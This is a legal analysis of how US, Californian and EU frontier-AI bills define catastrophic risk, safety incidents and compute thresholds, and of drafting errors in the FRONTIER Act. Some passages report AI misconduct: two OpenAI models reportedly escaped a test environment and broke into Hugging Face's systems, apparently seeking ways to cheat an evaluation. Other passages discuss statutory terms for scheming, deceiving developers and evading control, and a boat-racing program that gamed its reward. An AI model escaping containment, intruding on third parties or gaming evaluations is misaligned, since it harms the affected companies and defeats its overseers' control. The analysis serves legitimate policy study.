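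The harm must amount to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Hospitals, coroners and insurers could supply figures after the event, but a suspension order would have to rest on forecasts by epidemiologists or security specialists. "Serious injury" is undefined. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, which leaves unclear whether a company has lost property when thieves copy its data, or when its systems are down for a week and it earns nothing.

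All of this harm must come from "a single incident". If a model extorted $600,000 from each of 2,000 companies, for a total of $1.2 billion, the developer would argue that there had been 2,000 incidents. The July 2025 version of SB 53 avoided this argument by adding "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would need evidence of common instructions or shared servers to show that the thefts were a single incident. It could get that evidence from the developer's logs and from the firms that investigated the thefts.

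The incident must also involve conduct on the bill's list. For weapons, that means assistance that is not publicly available. A developer could argue that help from a chatbot open to everyone is itself publicly available. The Office of Rep. Trahan summarises the clause as assistance "not otherwise publicly available". Adding "otherwise" to the bill would defeat this argument. A court would probably reject the argument anyway, since accepting it would exempt the most widely used models.

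The bill's exclusion for public information covers only information from sources other than foundation models, its term for general-purpose models. If a competitor's free model already gives equally good help, that help doesn't count as public under the exclusion, even though it is publicly available in the ordinary sense. The definition therefore contains two different baselines.

The list also includes conduct without "meaningful" human supervision that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it. Activity logs could show whether anyone supervised the model, but not whether the supervision was meaningful, for example if one employee approved 500 actions an hour. The listed crimes also depend on a state of mind, and the bill does not explain which one to attribute to the hypothetical person. The closest thing to evidence would be any record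 of the model's reasoning, which the developer would hold.

The exclusions may shift some of the burden of proof to the developer, because US courts often require the party relying on an exception to prove it. The developer's experts could search for published material in a "substantially similar form". For the exclusion covering lawful federal activity, the government would hold the evidence, and some of it may be secret. The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The definition already requires material contribution, so this exclusion does not change its scope, but it gives the parties a reason to argue over who must prove whether the model materially contributed.

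### One trial under three definitions

Suppose an evaluator recruits 100 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Half are allowed to use only the internet, and 20% of them succeed. The other half are also allowed to use the model, and 40% of them succeed. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

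The definition in Executive Order 14110 is the easiest of the three to satisfy. The participants are non-experts, and the model doubled their success rate. Because the trial measures what the order describes, an official could reasonably conclude that the model qualifies, though a developer could reply that 60% still failed and that the barrier is therefore not "substantially" lower.

SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance", which the trial does not measure. The evaluator would need to add a third group, advised by a human specialist. If 70% of that group succeeded, the model's help would fall well short of an expert's, so the doubling that satisfied the executive order would not satisfy SB 53. If the third group also reached 40%, the model's help would appear to match an expert's. The statute does not specify this method, and a court might prefer to have specialists grade the model's answers.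 Grading could give the opposite result if the model's advice was excellent but the novices were too clumsy to follow it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends on why the second group did better. The first group had the internet, so the model evidently provided something that people had not found there, though it may only have saved them time by collecting published instructions. If the transcripts show that every useful sentence has a close match in a public source, the developer can rely on the exclusion for public information. If the model instead diagnosed a failed attempt from photographs, the help was specific to that person and no public source contained it. A model that falls outside SB 53 because it is worse than an expert could therefore still fall under the FRONTIER Act, because its modest help is unavailable elsewhere.

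Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the authority must then show that this ability creates a material risk of harm on the scale the definition requires. Suppose the weapon takes four independent steps, each as difficult as the tested one. A novice's chance of completing all four would rise from 0.16% (0.2⁴) to 2.56% (0.4⁴). Doubling the chance of success at each step makes overall success sixteen times as likely, but more than 97% of attempts would still fail. The authority's lawyer would cite the sixteenfold increase, and the company's lawyer would cite the failure rate. Neither figure accounts for how many people would try, which a laboratory cannot measure.

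The executive order applied to the ability alone, so it required no such calculation. A capability definition like this is easier to apply before release, but it would also cover a model that only a few trusted researchers could ever use.

### Research terms in legal text

Researchers say a model is "scheming" when it pursues aims that it hides from its developers. The term reached Congress in 2025 in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would test large models for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include "scheming behavior" and loss of control.

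A regulator would struggle to prove scheming in court, because it would have to show that the model had an aim and concealed it, rather than making a mistake or copying a pattern from its training data. In this bill, however, the term mainly defines what the department looks for. The penalty of at least $1 million a day applies to developers that refuse to take part in the testing programme or release a model without complying. Both violations are easy to prove, so an unsettled research term causes fewer problems here than it would in a clause that set the penalty.

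SB 53 describes something close to scheming in more observable terms. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A false entry in a log is easier to prove than a hidden aim, although a defence lawyer could still ask whether software deceives anyone or only produces false output.

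"Evading control" and "loss of control" are less precise. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use both phrases without defining them. The executive order specified evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", but the later texts dropped those words. If a developer can still switch off a model that has left its test environment, its lawyers could argue that the developer never lost control. Both later texts also refer to evading the control of a user, which, read literally, could include a model that refuses a user's instruction because the developer trained it to refuse.

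The definition of catastrophic risk excludes trivial cases by setting casualty and damage thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents sets no such threshold for "loss of control of such model". Developers would have to report every incident that fits the phrase, and engineers could disagree about whether an agent that deleted the wrong files had escaped control or only performed badly. A drafter could settle this by listing observable events, such as a model acting on a computer system that its operator had not authorised it to use.

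### A state bill that defines capability alone

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a template for state AI product liability laws in 2026. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* defines a frontier AI model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought. The model must also be capable of causing death, substantial injury or illness, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure "if the model were to operate without meaningful human control".

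Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, this definition has no minimum number of casualties, no list of weapons and no comparison with public sources. It should still apply as training methods change, because it does not depend on any particular one. But a court would have to imagine the model operating without control, and the text does not specify what equipment the model would be connected to. Almost any general-purpose chatbot could kill someone if a hospital connected it to a drug pump without supervision. Under Schuett's requirements, the definition is flexible but imprecise, and probably over-inclusive.

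The consequences are milder than under the FRONTIER Act, though. A model that meets the definition legally counts as a product, but an injured person must still prove that it was defective and caused the harm. No official can suspend a model for meeting the definition.

Tsalidis would also address the problem of who holds the evidence by requiring developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. SB 53 has a narrower rule. It requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years.

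### SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the models were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the existing rules on disclosure and enforcement.

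The conduct resembles an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. But the duty to report depends on the separate definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and neither article reports that anyone was hurt. The same condition applies to unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once that risk has materialised, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing in the reports suggests harm on that scale.

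The clause on deception comes closest. It applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the models were under evaluation. California's Attorney General could have argued that this evaluation tested a different skill and was not designed to elicit deception of the developer. But the state would also have had to show that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" and that the models used deception, although the reports describe them exploiting a security flaw.

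SB 53 does not limit critical safety incidents to released models, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The models' unreleased status, which press coverage focused on, therefore did not rule out an incident report. The loss of control fell outside the law because it did not cause the required injury. Legislators had narrowed that requirement during 2025. In the July version, loss of control also counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", which might have included Hugging Face's costs in dealing with the break-in.

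Some other texts would probably have required a report of the incident. SB 1047's term "artificial intelligence safety incident", reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control, which would cover the incident if a court accepted that an escape from a test environment was a loss of control. New York's amended act repeats SB 53's condition of death or bodily injury, so it would not have covered the incident.

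On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had not supported before Governor Newsom signed it. The company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal, as quoted by The Next Web, describes these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

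This wording is easier to apply than "loss of control" because an investigator can establish from server records whether a model got past a security barrier and what it could then read. It also requires no injury or minimum amount of damage. But it joins its two conditions with "and", so an attack that wiped a hospital's records without exposing them might not count. Unless the amendment also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer with a duty to monitor could detect the next such break-in and have no duty to report it to the state.

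Critics mostly questioned OpenAI's motives. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's dealings with the bill, welcomed the specific request but found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider described the cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how capable its unreleased models are and then takes credit for restraint. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that AI firms cannot complain about an irresponsible race while they fight sensible rules. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI's request.

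Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, raised the objection most relevant to the drafting. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of monitoring could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the protections might still be necessary. How far he is right depends on which defined term the amendment uses. If the duty falls on every "frontier developer", smaller companies must pay for monitoring too. If it falls only on a "large frontier developer", companies below the revenue threshold are exempt, even though their models could break into another company's systems.

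## Compute thresholds and the power to update them

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act limit their rules on catastrophic risk to frontier models, which both define as models trained with more than a set number of operations. If the models that broke into Hugging Face had fallen below that number, neither text would have required OpenAI to report the attack, even if it had killed someone.

### Why drafters count operations

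A developer can estimate training compute before training a model, whereas officials can test the model's capabilities only once it exists. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of one) of training text. Training a model with 650 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (6.5×10^11) × (2×10^13), or 7.8×10^25 operations. An auditor can check the figure afterwards against data-centre records. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second would need about 113 days.

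A company can therefore learn early which rules apply to it, and a court can reach a yes-or-no answer without deciding what counts as expert help. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out. Compute is still probably the best technical measure available. The paper notes that it tracks performance more closely than parameter count or dataset size does, and that developers would find it hard to manipulate.

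Drafters can also set a separate threshold for a particular danger. Executive Order 14110 used 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a small specialist model could be dangerous in that field.

### How a number drifts from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by LawAI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure than its place in the race. The program learned to drive in circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses, and never finished the course.

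A proxy can be useful even if it is imperfect. The article borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Drivers and police can apply a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit much more easily than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. But the link between compute and capability changes from year to year, while the link between speed and danger stays roughly the same.

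US export controls on supercomputers had the same weakness. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers made abroad soon caught up, and the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 took it to 85,000 million, over 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link many unrestricted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government kept the measure until 2006. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the measure bore no significant relation to its purpose for nearly seven years.

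An AI compute threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time. Cheaper computing lets companies far behind the leaders exceed the threshold, while better training methods give models below it abilities that once required much more compute. In the article's example, training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Raising a compute threshold exempts companies that pose little risk, but it also exempts more of the models that were trained efficiently, and lowering it covers more of both. Once the relationship between compute and capability has changed enough, an agency has to change what it measures as well as the threshold.

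### Second conditions in the EU and US texts

Most drafters have added a second condition to the compute line, and these conditions work in different directions.

| Text | Compute line | Second condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Or "high-impact capabilities" shown in another way | Can bring in models below the line |
| Executive Order 14110, interim definition | 10^26 | None for general-purpose models | None |
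| SB 1047, May 2024 version | 10^26 | Or performance like that of a 2024 model above the line | Brings in efficient models |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26 | And a training cost above $100 million | Leaves out cheap models |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties | Relieves smaller companies |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, for the heavier duties | Relieves smaller companies |

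The EU AI Act uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on seven criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

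Under the comparison with the most advanced models, a model that ranked among the best in 2024 may no longer be covered in 2026 because newer models have surpassed it, even though it is just as dangerous. The presumption keeps such a model covered if it used enough compute.

The threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 reflected the technology of its day. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models at the time used 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so a model at 10^26 would have gone significantly beyond what was known.

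The May 2024 version of SB 1047 was meant to preserve that meaning as methods improved. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would then need only 2.5×10^25 operations in 2026, and the bill would still have covered it. But if the best models of 2024 had used no more than 5×10^25 operations, developers would have had to compare their models with a 10^26 model that perhaps nobody had trained.

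The final version dropped this alternative and required a training cost of more than $100 million in addition to the compute. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations cost $200 million in 2024 and the price of computing halves every two years. By 2026 the same run would cost $100 million and fall outside the definition, and by 2028 a developer would need more than 2×10^26 operations to be covered. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the cost figure. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to cover efficient models, any that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been excluded.

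### Whether later training counts

Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The total of 1.1×10^26 is 10% above the 10^26 threshold, although pre-training alone is 20% below it.

The FRONTIER Act, whose text misprints the threshold, counts operations from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". SB 53 has nearly the same rule, so both would cover this model. The interim definition in Executive Order 14110 applied to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and did not mention later training. An official could have argued that reinforcement learning is training in the ordinary sense of the word, but the developer could have disputed this.

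The final version of SB 1047 had a separate rule for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. It applied if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The later training in the example used exactly 3×10^25 operations, but the rule would not apply because the original model had used only 8×10^25 and was not itself covered. The resulting model, trained with 1.1×10^26 operations in total, would have fallen under neither rule unless a court treated the reinforcement learning as part of the original training.

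Good evidence supports counting later training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that the measure has serious drawbacks as a limit, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports this with Anthropic's own loss figures.

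*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, compares OpenAI's models by their loss and their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss of 0.876 but scored 137, well below o3, which scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A compute threshold that ignored reinforcement learning would risk the same mistake.

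However, counting later training creates new disputes. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each task, and the developer uses the results to adjust the model. If 2.2×10^25 of the 3×10^25 operations in the example went into generating attempts, a developer that counted only the adjustments would report a total of 8.8×10^25. The words "computing for" reinforcement learning probably cover both steps, but a drafter could remove the doubt in one sentence. The preamble to the EU AI Act also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the FRONTIER Act does not mention.

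It also becomes harder to know in advance whether a rule applies. A developer may plan a small amount of reinforcement learning, find that it works well, do more, and cross the compute threshold months later, perhaps in an update to a model that customers already use.

Two companies may also each do part of a model's training. If one publishes a model after 8×10^25 operations and another adds 3×10^25, the FRONTIER Act appears to make the second company a frontier developer, because the Act counts the training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The second company may be unable to find out how much compute the first one used.

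### Anthropic's models below the line

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家 reports that many used far fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Omitting reinforcement learning therefore does not explain why the models fell below the threshold. A commenter there quotes the company as saying that the models below the threshold include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

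SB 53's compute threshold is meant to identify frontier models, but it now misses these Claude models, which anyone in the industry would consider frontier models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most leading models, unless "far less" than 10^26 means less than 10^25 in some cases.

Anthropic may still be covered through another model. Kaplan's statement concerned most of the models, and the LessWrong commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks it is consistent with the company having used more compute for its largest ones, Mythos and Fable. SB 53 makes anyone who has trained even one frontier model a frontier developer, and that status does not expire.

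The company's status does not bring its other models under the law, though. Suppose a developer has trained one model with 2×10^26 operations and sells five others trained with 6×10^25 each. Under the FRONTIER Act it must publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only "each frontier model", so it can leave out the five. The developer also would not have to report losing control of one of the five. A developer that had trained only the five smaller models would have none of these duties, even with annual revenue of $50 billion.

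The gap is wider if the large model wrote text used to train the small ones. Developers often train smaller models this way, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with little compute. The rules on later training count compute that a developer applies to an existing model. A small model trained from scratch on a large model's output is a new model, so the large model's operations probably do not count towards its total.

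backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since less compute may be enough than their designers assumed. It also shows how little outsiders know. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on those estimates could have treated some models as covered when they were not.

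### Who can change the number

The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks, for example because algorithms have improved. It can also designate a single dangerous model without changing the threshold.

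In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.14*, 2025). The definition of "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a description that fits the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

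The department must look for definitions that are simple and that developers can apply before they start training. Both criteria favour compute. It must also look for definitions that people outside the company can verify, a criterion compute meets less well because the developer holds the exact count. If a federal law adopts its own definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

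Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom has already recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This is separate from the compute used to train a model, and disclosing it would reveal something about a company's progress even when each of its models stays below the compute threshold.

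The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances usually call for a lower threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that models at 5×10^25 had become dangerous could only publish a finding that no increase was warranted and wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

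Letting an agency raise a threshold but not lower it prevents the agency from extending its own authority to small companies. This rule would also have suited the supercomputer controls, which kept covering machines that anyone could buy. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that AI thresholds are now becoming too high instead.

### Legal limits on US agencies

Even a federal agency with full power to change a threshold would need time, because it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and issue a final rule. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years, with an average of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. The FRONTIER Act would add at least 180 days before a new threshold took effect. At the Transportation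 Department's average speed, the whole process would take about two years. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, it would fall by three-quarters in that time.

Agencies can move faster when they have "good cause" to skip some of these steps. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit within the limits. The department restricted the redesigned chips a year later and waived the usual 30-day wait, so the new rule took effect in less than a week.

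The end of judicial deference in *Loper Bright* matters less if Congress expressly tells an agency to define a term. The federal pesticide law, for example, defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. But an agency has only the power that the statute gives it, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that authority to update a compute threshold might not allow an agency to switch to another measure when compute is no longer a useful one.

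A broader grant of authority raises a problem under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under this doctrine, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with very little compute. If the agency then adopted a capability test, a sceptical court could hold that Congress had not clearly authorised the change. A drafter could reduce this risk by listing the permitted measures in the statute, such as compute, benchmark results and spending, and stating that the agency may replace one with another.

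The nondelegation doctrine is a smaller obstacle. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. The Court kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), though some commentators had expected a stricter one. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and no others, would probably meet it.

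An agency might also want to use a measure that a private body maintains, such as an index of benchmark results. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that an agency can incorporate a technical standard into a regulation only in a specified version, so it would need a new rule each time the private body revised its index. Congress can include future versions, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference work.

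A law that let a private body set the legal threshold outright would invite the objection that Congress had given public power to a private group. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role in running a telecommunications fund because the federal agency kept the final decision. An AI law could likewise have a technical group propose a threshold and an official adopt or reject it.

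### Regulating the company instead of the model

A legislature could avoid some of these problems with an entity-based trigger, which depends on a company's size or activities. The FRONTIER Act partly uses this approach. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. But both categories include only companies that have also crossed the compute threshold.

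If coverage depended only on a company's spending, the company could not avoid it by training its models more efficiently or by using one model to teach another. The rules could cover all five smaller models in the earlier example, along with any that the company used internally and never released. Regulators could start from accounts that companies already keep, and a company would usually know well in advance that its spending was approaching $1 billion.

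But spending is an even weaker sign of danger than compute. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on self-driving software that has nothing to do with biological weapons. A start-up could modify a powerful model that someone else had published and stay far below any spending threshold. Companies would also have to decide how much of a shared data centre or an engineer's salary counts as AI development, and regulators might be unable to inspect a foreign developer's accounts.

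The FRONTIER Act's financial test counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the threshold could cross it by doing more safety testing. The test also requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money but had no revenue would not be a large frontier developer, however advanced its models were.

Removing the compute test from the definition of "frontier developer" would achieve little by itself, because the duties to assess models and report incidents would still apply only to a "frontier model". A drafter would also have to redefine that term, perhaps as any general-purpose model that outperforms those the company has already assessed. The company's choice of tests could then affect which models were covered, so an official or outside assessor would have to approve the tests. The start-up with the modified model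 would remain exempt unless the law also let an official designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

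## Drafting errors and how far legal training prevents them

The FRONTIER Act depends on a compute threshold, which appears to be misprinted in the copy of the U.S. House of Representatives bill on Representative Trahan's website. That copy defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10✖26" operations, which means 10 times 26, or 260. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan gives the threshold as 10²⁶. The posted copy is dated 22 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced in the House the next day as H.R. 9925. Symbols sometimes change when software converts a file, so the official print may have the correct figure.

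A drafting error is a difference between what drafters meant and what their words do. Recent AI bills contain at least six kinds, and legal training helps prevent only some of them.

| Error | Example | Result | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined key phrase | "specifically regulating", in the Great American AI Act draft | Unclear which state laws would fall | A lawyer who knows how courts read similar phrases |
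| Circular or stacked definition | "substantial modification", in the FRONTIER Act | Two terms depend on each other | Anyone who traces each defined term |
| Duty with no sanction | Audits in the Great American AI Act draft | A developer may be free to ignore its auditor | A lawyer who has brought enforcement cases |
| Broken cross-reference | "subsection (l) of section 2", in the FRONTIER Act | The clause points to nothing | A proofreader or a simple program |
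| Wrong number or unit | "10✖26" | The rule covers every general-purpose model | An engineer |
| Unintended reach | "affiliate", in the FRONTIER Act | A parent company may escape the revenue test | Someone who tries the text on real companies |

### Slips in the FRONTIER Act

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 44 parameters would pass 260 operations after a single token of training text. A literal reading would make every general-purpose model a frontier model, including one that a university group trained for a class. The group would have to publish a report before releasing the model and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Each day of a violation could cost up to $1 million. The heavier duties would depend on money alone, so a bank that had spent $1 billion on AI and trained one small language model would need a safety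 framework.

Other ways of writing the number are safer. California's statute uses "10^26", which survives conversion to plain text. A Senate bill on GovInfo writes a computing threshold for data centres as a 1 followed by 20 zeros. This avoids the exponent, but a typist who drops one group of three zeros makes the threshold a thousand times too low.

The cross-reference errors probably arose when someone changed the list of definitions from letters to numbers without updating the references. File conversion cannot have caused them. Section 2 of the posted text numbers its definitions from (1) to (22), but other clauses cite them by letter. The definition of "frontier developer" refers to "subsection (l)" for the compute threshold, and later clauses cite subsections (k), (o), (p), (t) and (v) of section 2, which has no subsections. The letters match the order of the definitions. For example,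 l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, and the other five letters match their definitions in the same way.

The broken cross-reference makes the wrong threshold harder to correct. The Under Secretary of Commerce may raise the compute threshold by regulation, and so could in principle change 260 to 10²⁶ without going back to Congress. But the bill gives that power over the threshold "specified in subsection (l) of section 2", so the Under Secretary would first have to persuade a court to overlook the broken reference.

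Another reference points to an existing clause, but the wrong one. The bill is meant to stop a state attorney general from suing a developer over a violation while the US Attorney General is already suing over it. The bar applies when the US Attorney General sues "under subparagraph (A)", but that subparagraph authorises suits by the states, and the federal power to sue is in a different paragraph. Read literally, the bar never applies, so a developer could face both suits at once.

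The bill also requires developers to provide "the summaries described in this subsection" in a machine-readable format, but the subsection describes a report, not summaries. A developer that posted an ordinary document could argue that the requirement applied to nothing.

The circular definition is harder to find because each half looks sensible. When developers add up the compute behind a model, they must include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". The bill separately defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. A developer may therefore need to count the compute used in substantial modifications to learn whether its model is a frontier model, but by definition only a frontier model can be substantially modified.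 The definition is also about deployment, so it doesn't fit a count of training compute.

The matching sentence in California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, uses "material" instead of "substantial". Copying that word into the FRONTIER Act would not have helped, because the Act defines "material modification" as a change to a safety framework. "Other later training" would avoid both defined terms.

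Stacked definitions cause trouble even when they are not circular. An independent verification organisation must judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate for achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must therefore interpret "adequate" a second time, and must also weigh commercial and scientific benefits against a chance of mass deaths.

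The definition of "affiliate" could exempt laboratories owned by large companies. A developer counts its affiliates' revenue towards the financial thresholds, but the definition covers only control "through an intermediary". US securities rules use a similar phrase that begins "directly, or indirectly", and the drafter seems to have omitted those words. Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $20 million and spends $2 billion on AI, and a parent company with revenue of $100 billion owns all its shares directly. There is no intermediary, so the parent's revenue arguably does not count, which would leave the laboratory below the $50 million in revenue needed to be a large frontier developer. The laboratory would be covered if the parent held the shares through a subsidiary.

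Professional drafters very probably handled this text. It has the line numbers, file path and time stamp of the U.S. House of Representatives' drafting system, as does the House's June draft. The format does not prove who worded each clause, and the subsection on registration cites its own paragraphs in a different style from most of the bill, which may mean that staff combined material from several sources. Seven weeks separated the two versions. Lawyers under that time pressure make copying mistakes, as other people do, and a program that checked every reference would have found several of the mistakes in this text.

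### When courts correct a slip

US courts will correct a scrivener's error, an obvious mistake in writing down a law, if they are sure that it is a mistake and sure what the legislature meant. In *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 act seemed to put a banking provision inside a section that Congress later replaced. The Supreme Court held that the provision was still in force, because the structure and subject of the act showed that the punctuation was wrong.

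The Court is less willing to correct a drafting error when the literal words produce a workable rule, even a strange one. A federal law once required holders of mining claims to file papers each year "prior to December 31". Congress very likely meant the end of the year, but in *United States v. Locke* (1985) the Court refused to accept a filing made on 31 December. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004) it declined to restore words missing from a bankruptcy provision, although their absence left the sentence ungrammatical.

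A court would very probably read "10✖26" as 10²⁶. California's nearly identical sentence and the sponsor's summary both give that figure, and a threshold of 10 times 26, or 260, would exclude nothing. The correction would also narrow the law, so no developer could complain that it had lacked notice of a duty.

The definition of "affiliate" is different because its literal meaning is odd but workable, and a court that corrected it would expose a company to penalties that the words do not clearly impose. The company's counsel would cite *Locke* and *Lamie*, and also *Diamond Roofing*, where the court refused to extend a floor standard to roofs. The less conspicuous error could therefore do more lasting damage. Both errors are easy to fix while the bill is still in committee.

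### "Specifically regulating"

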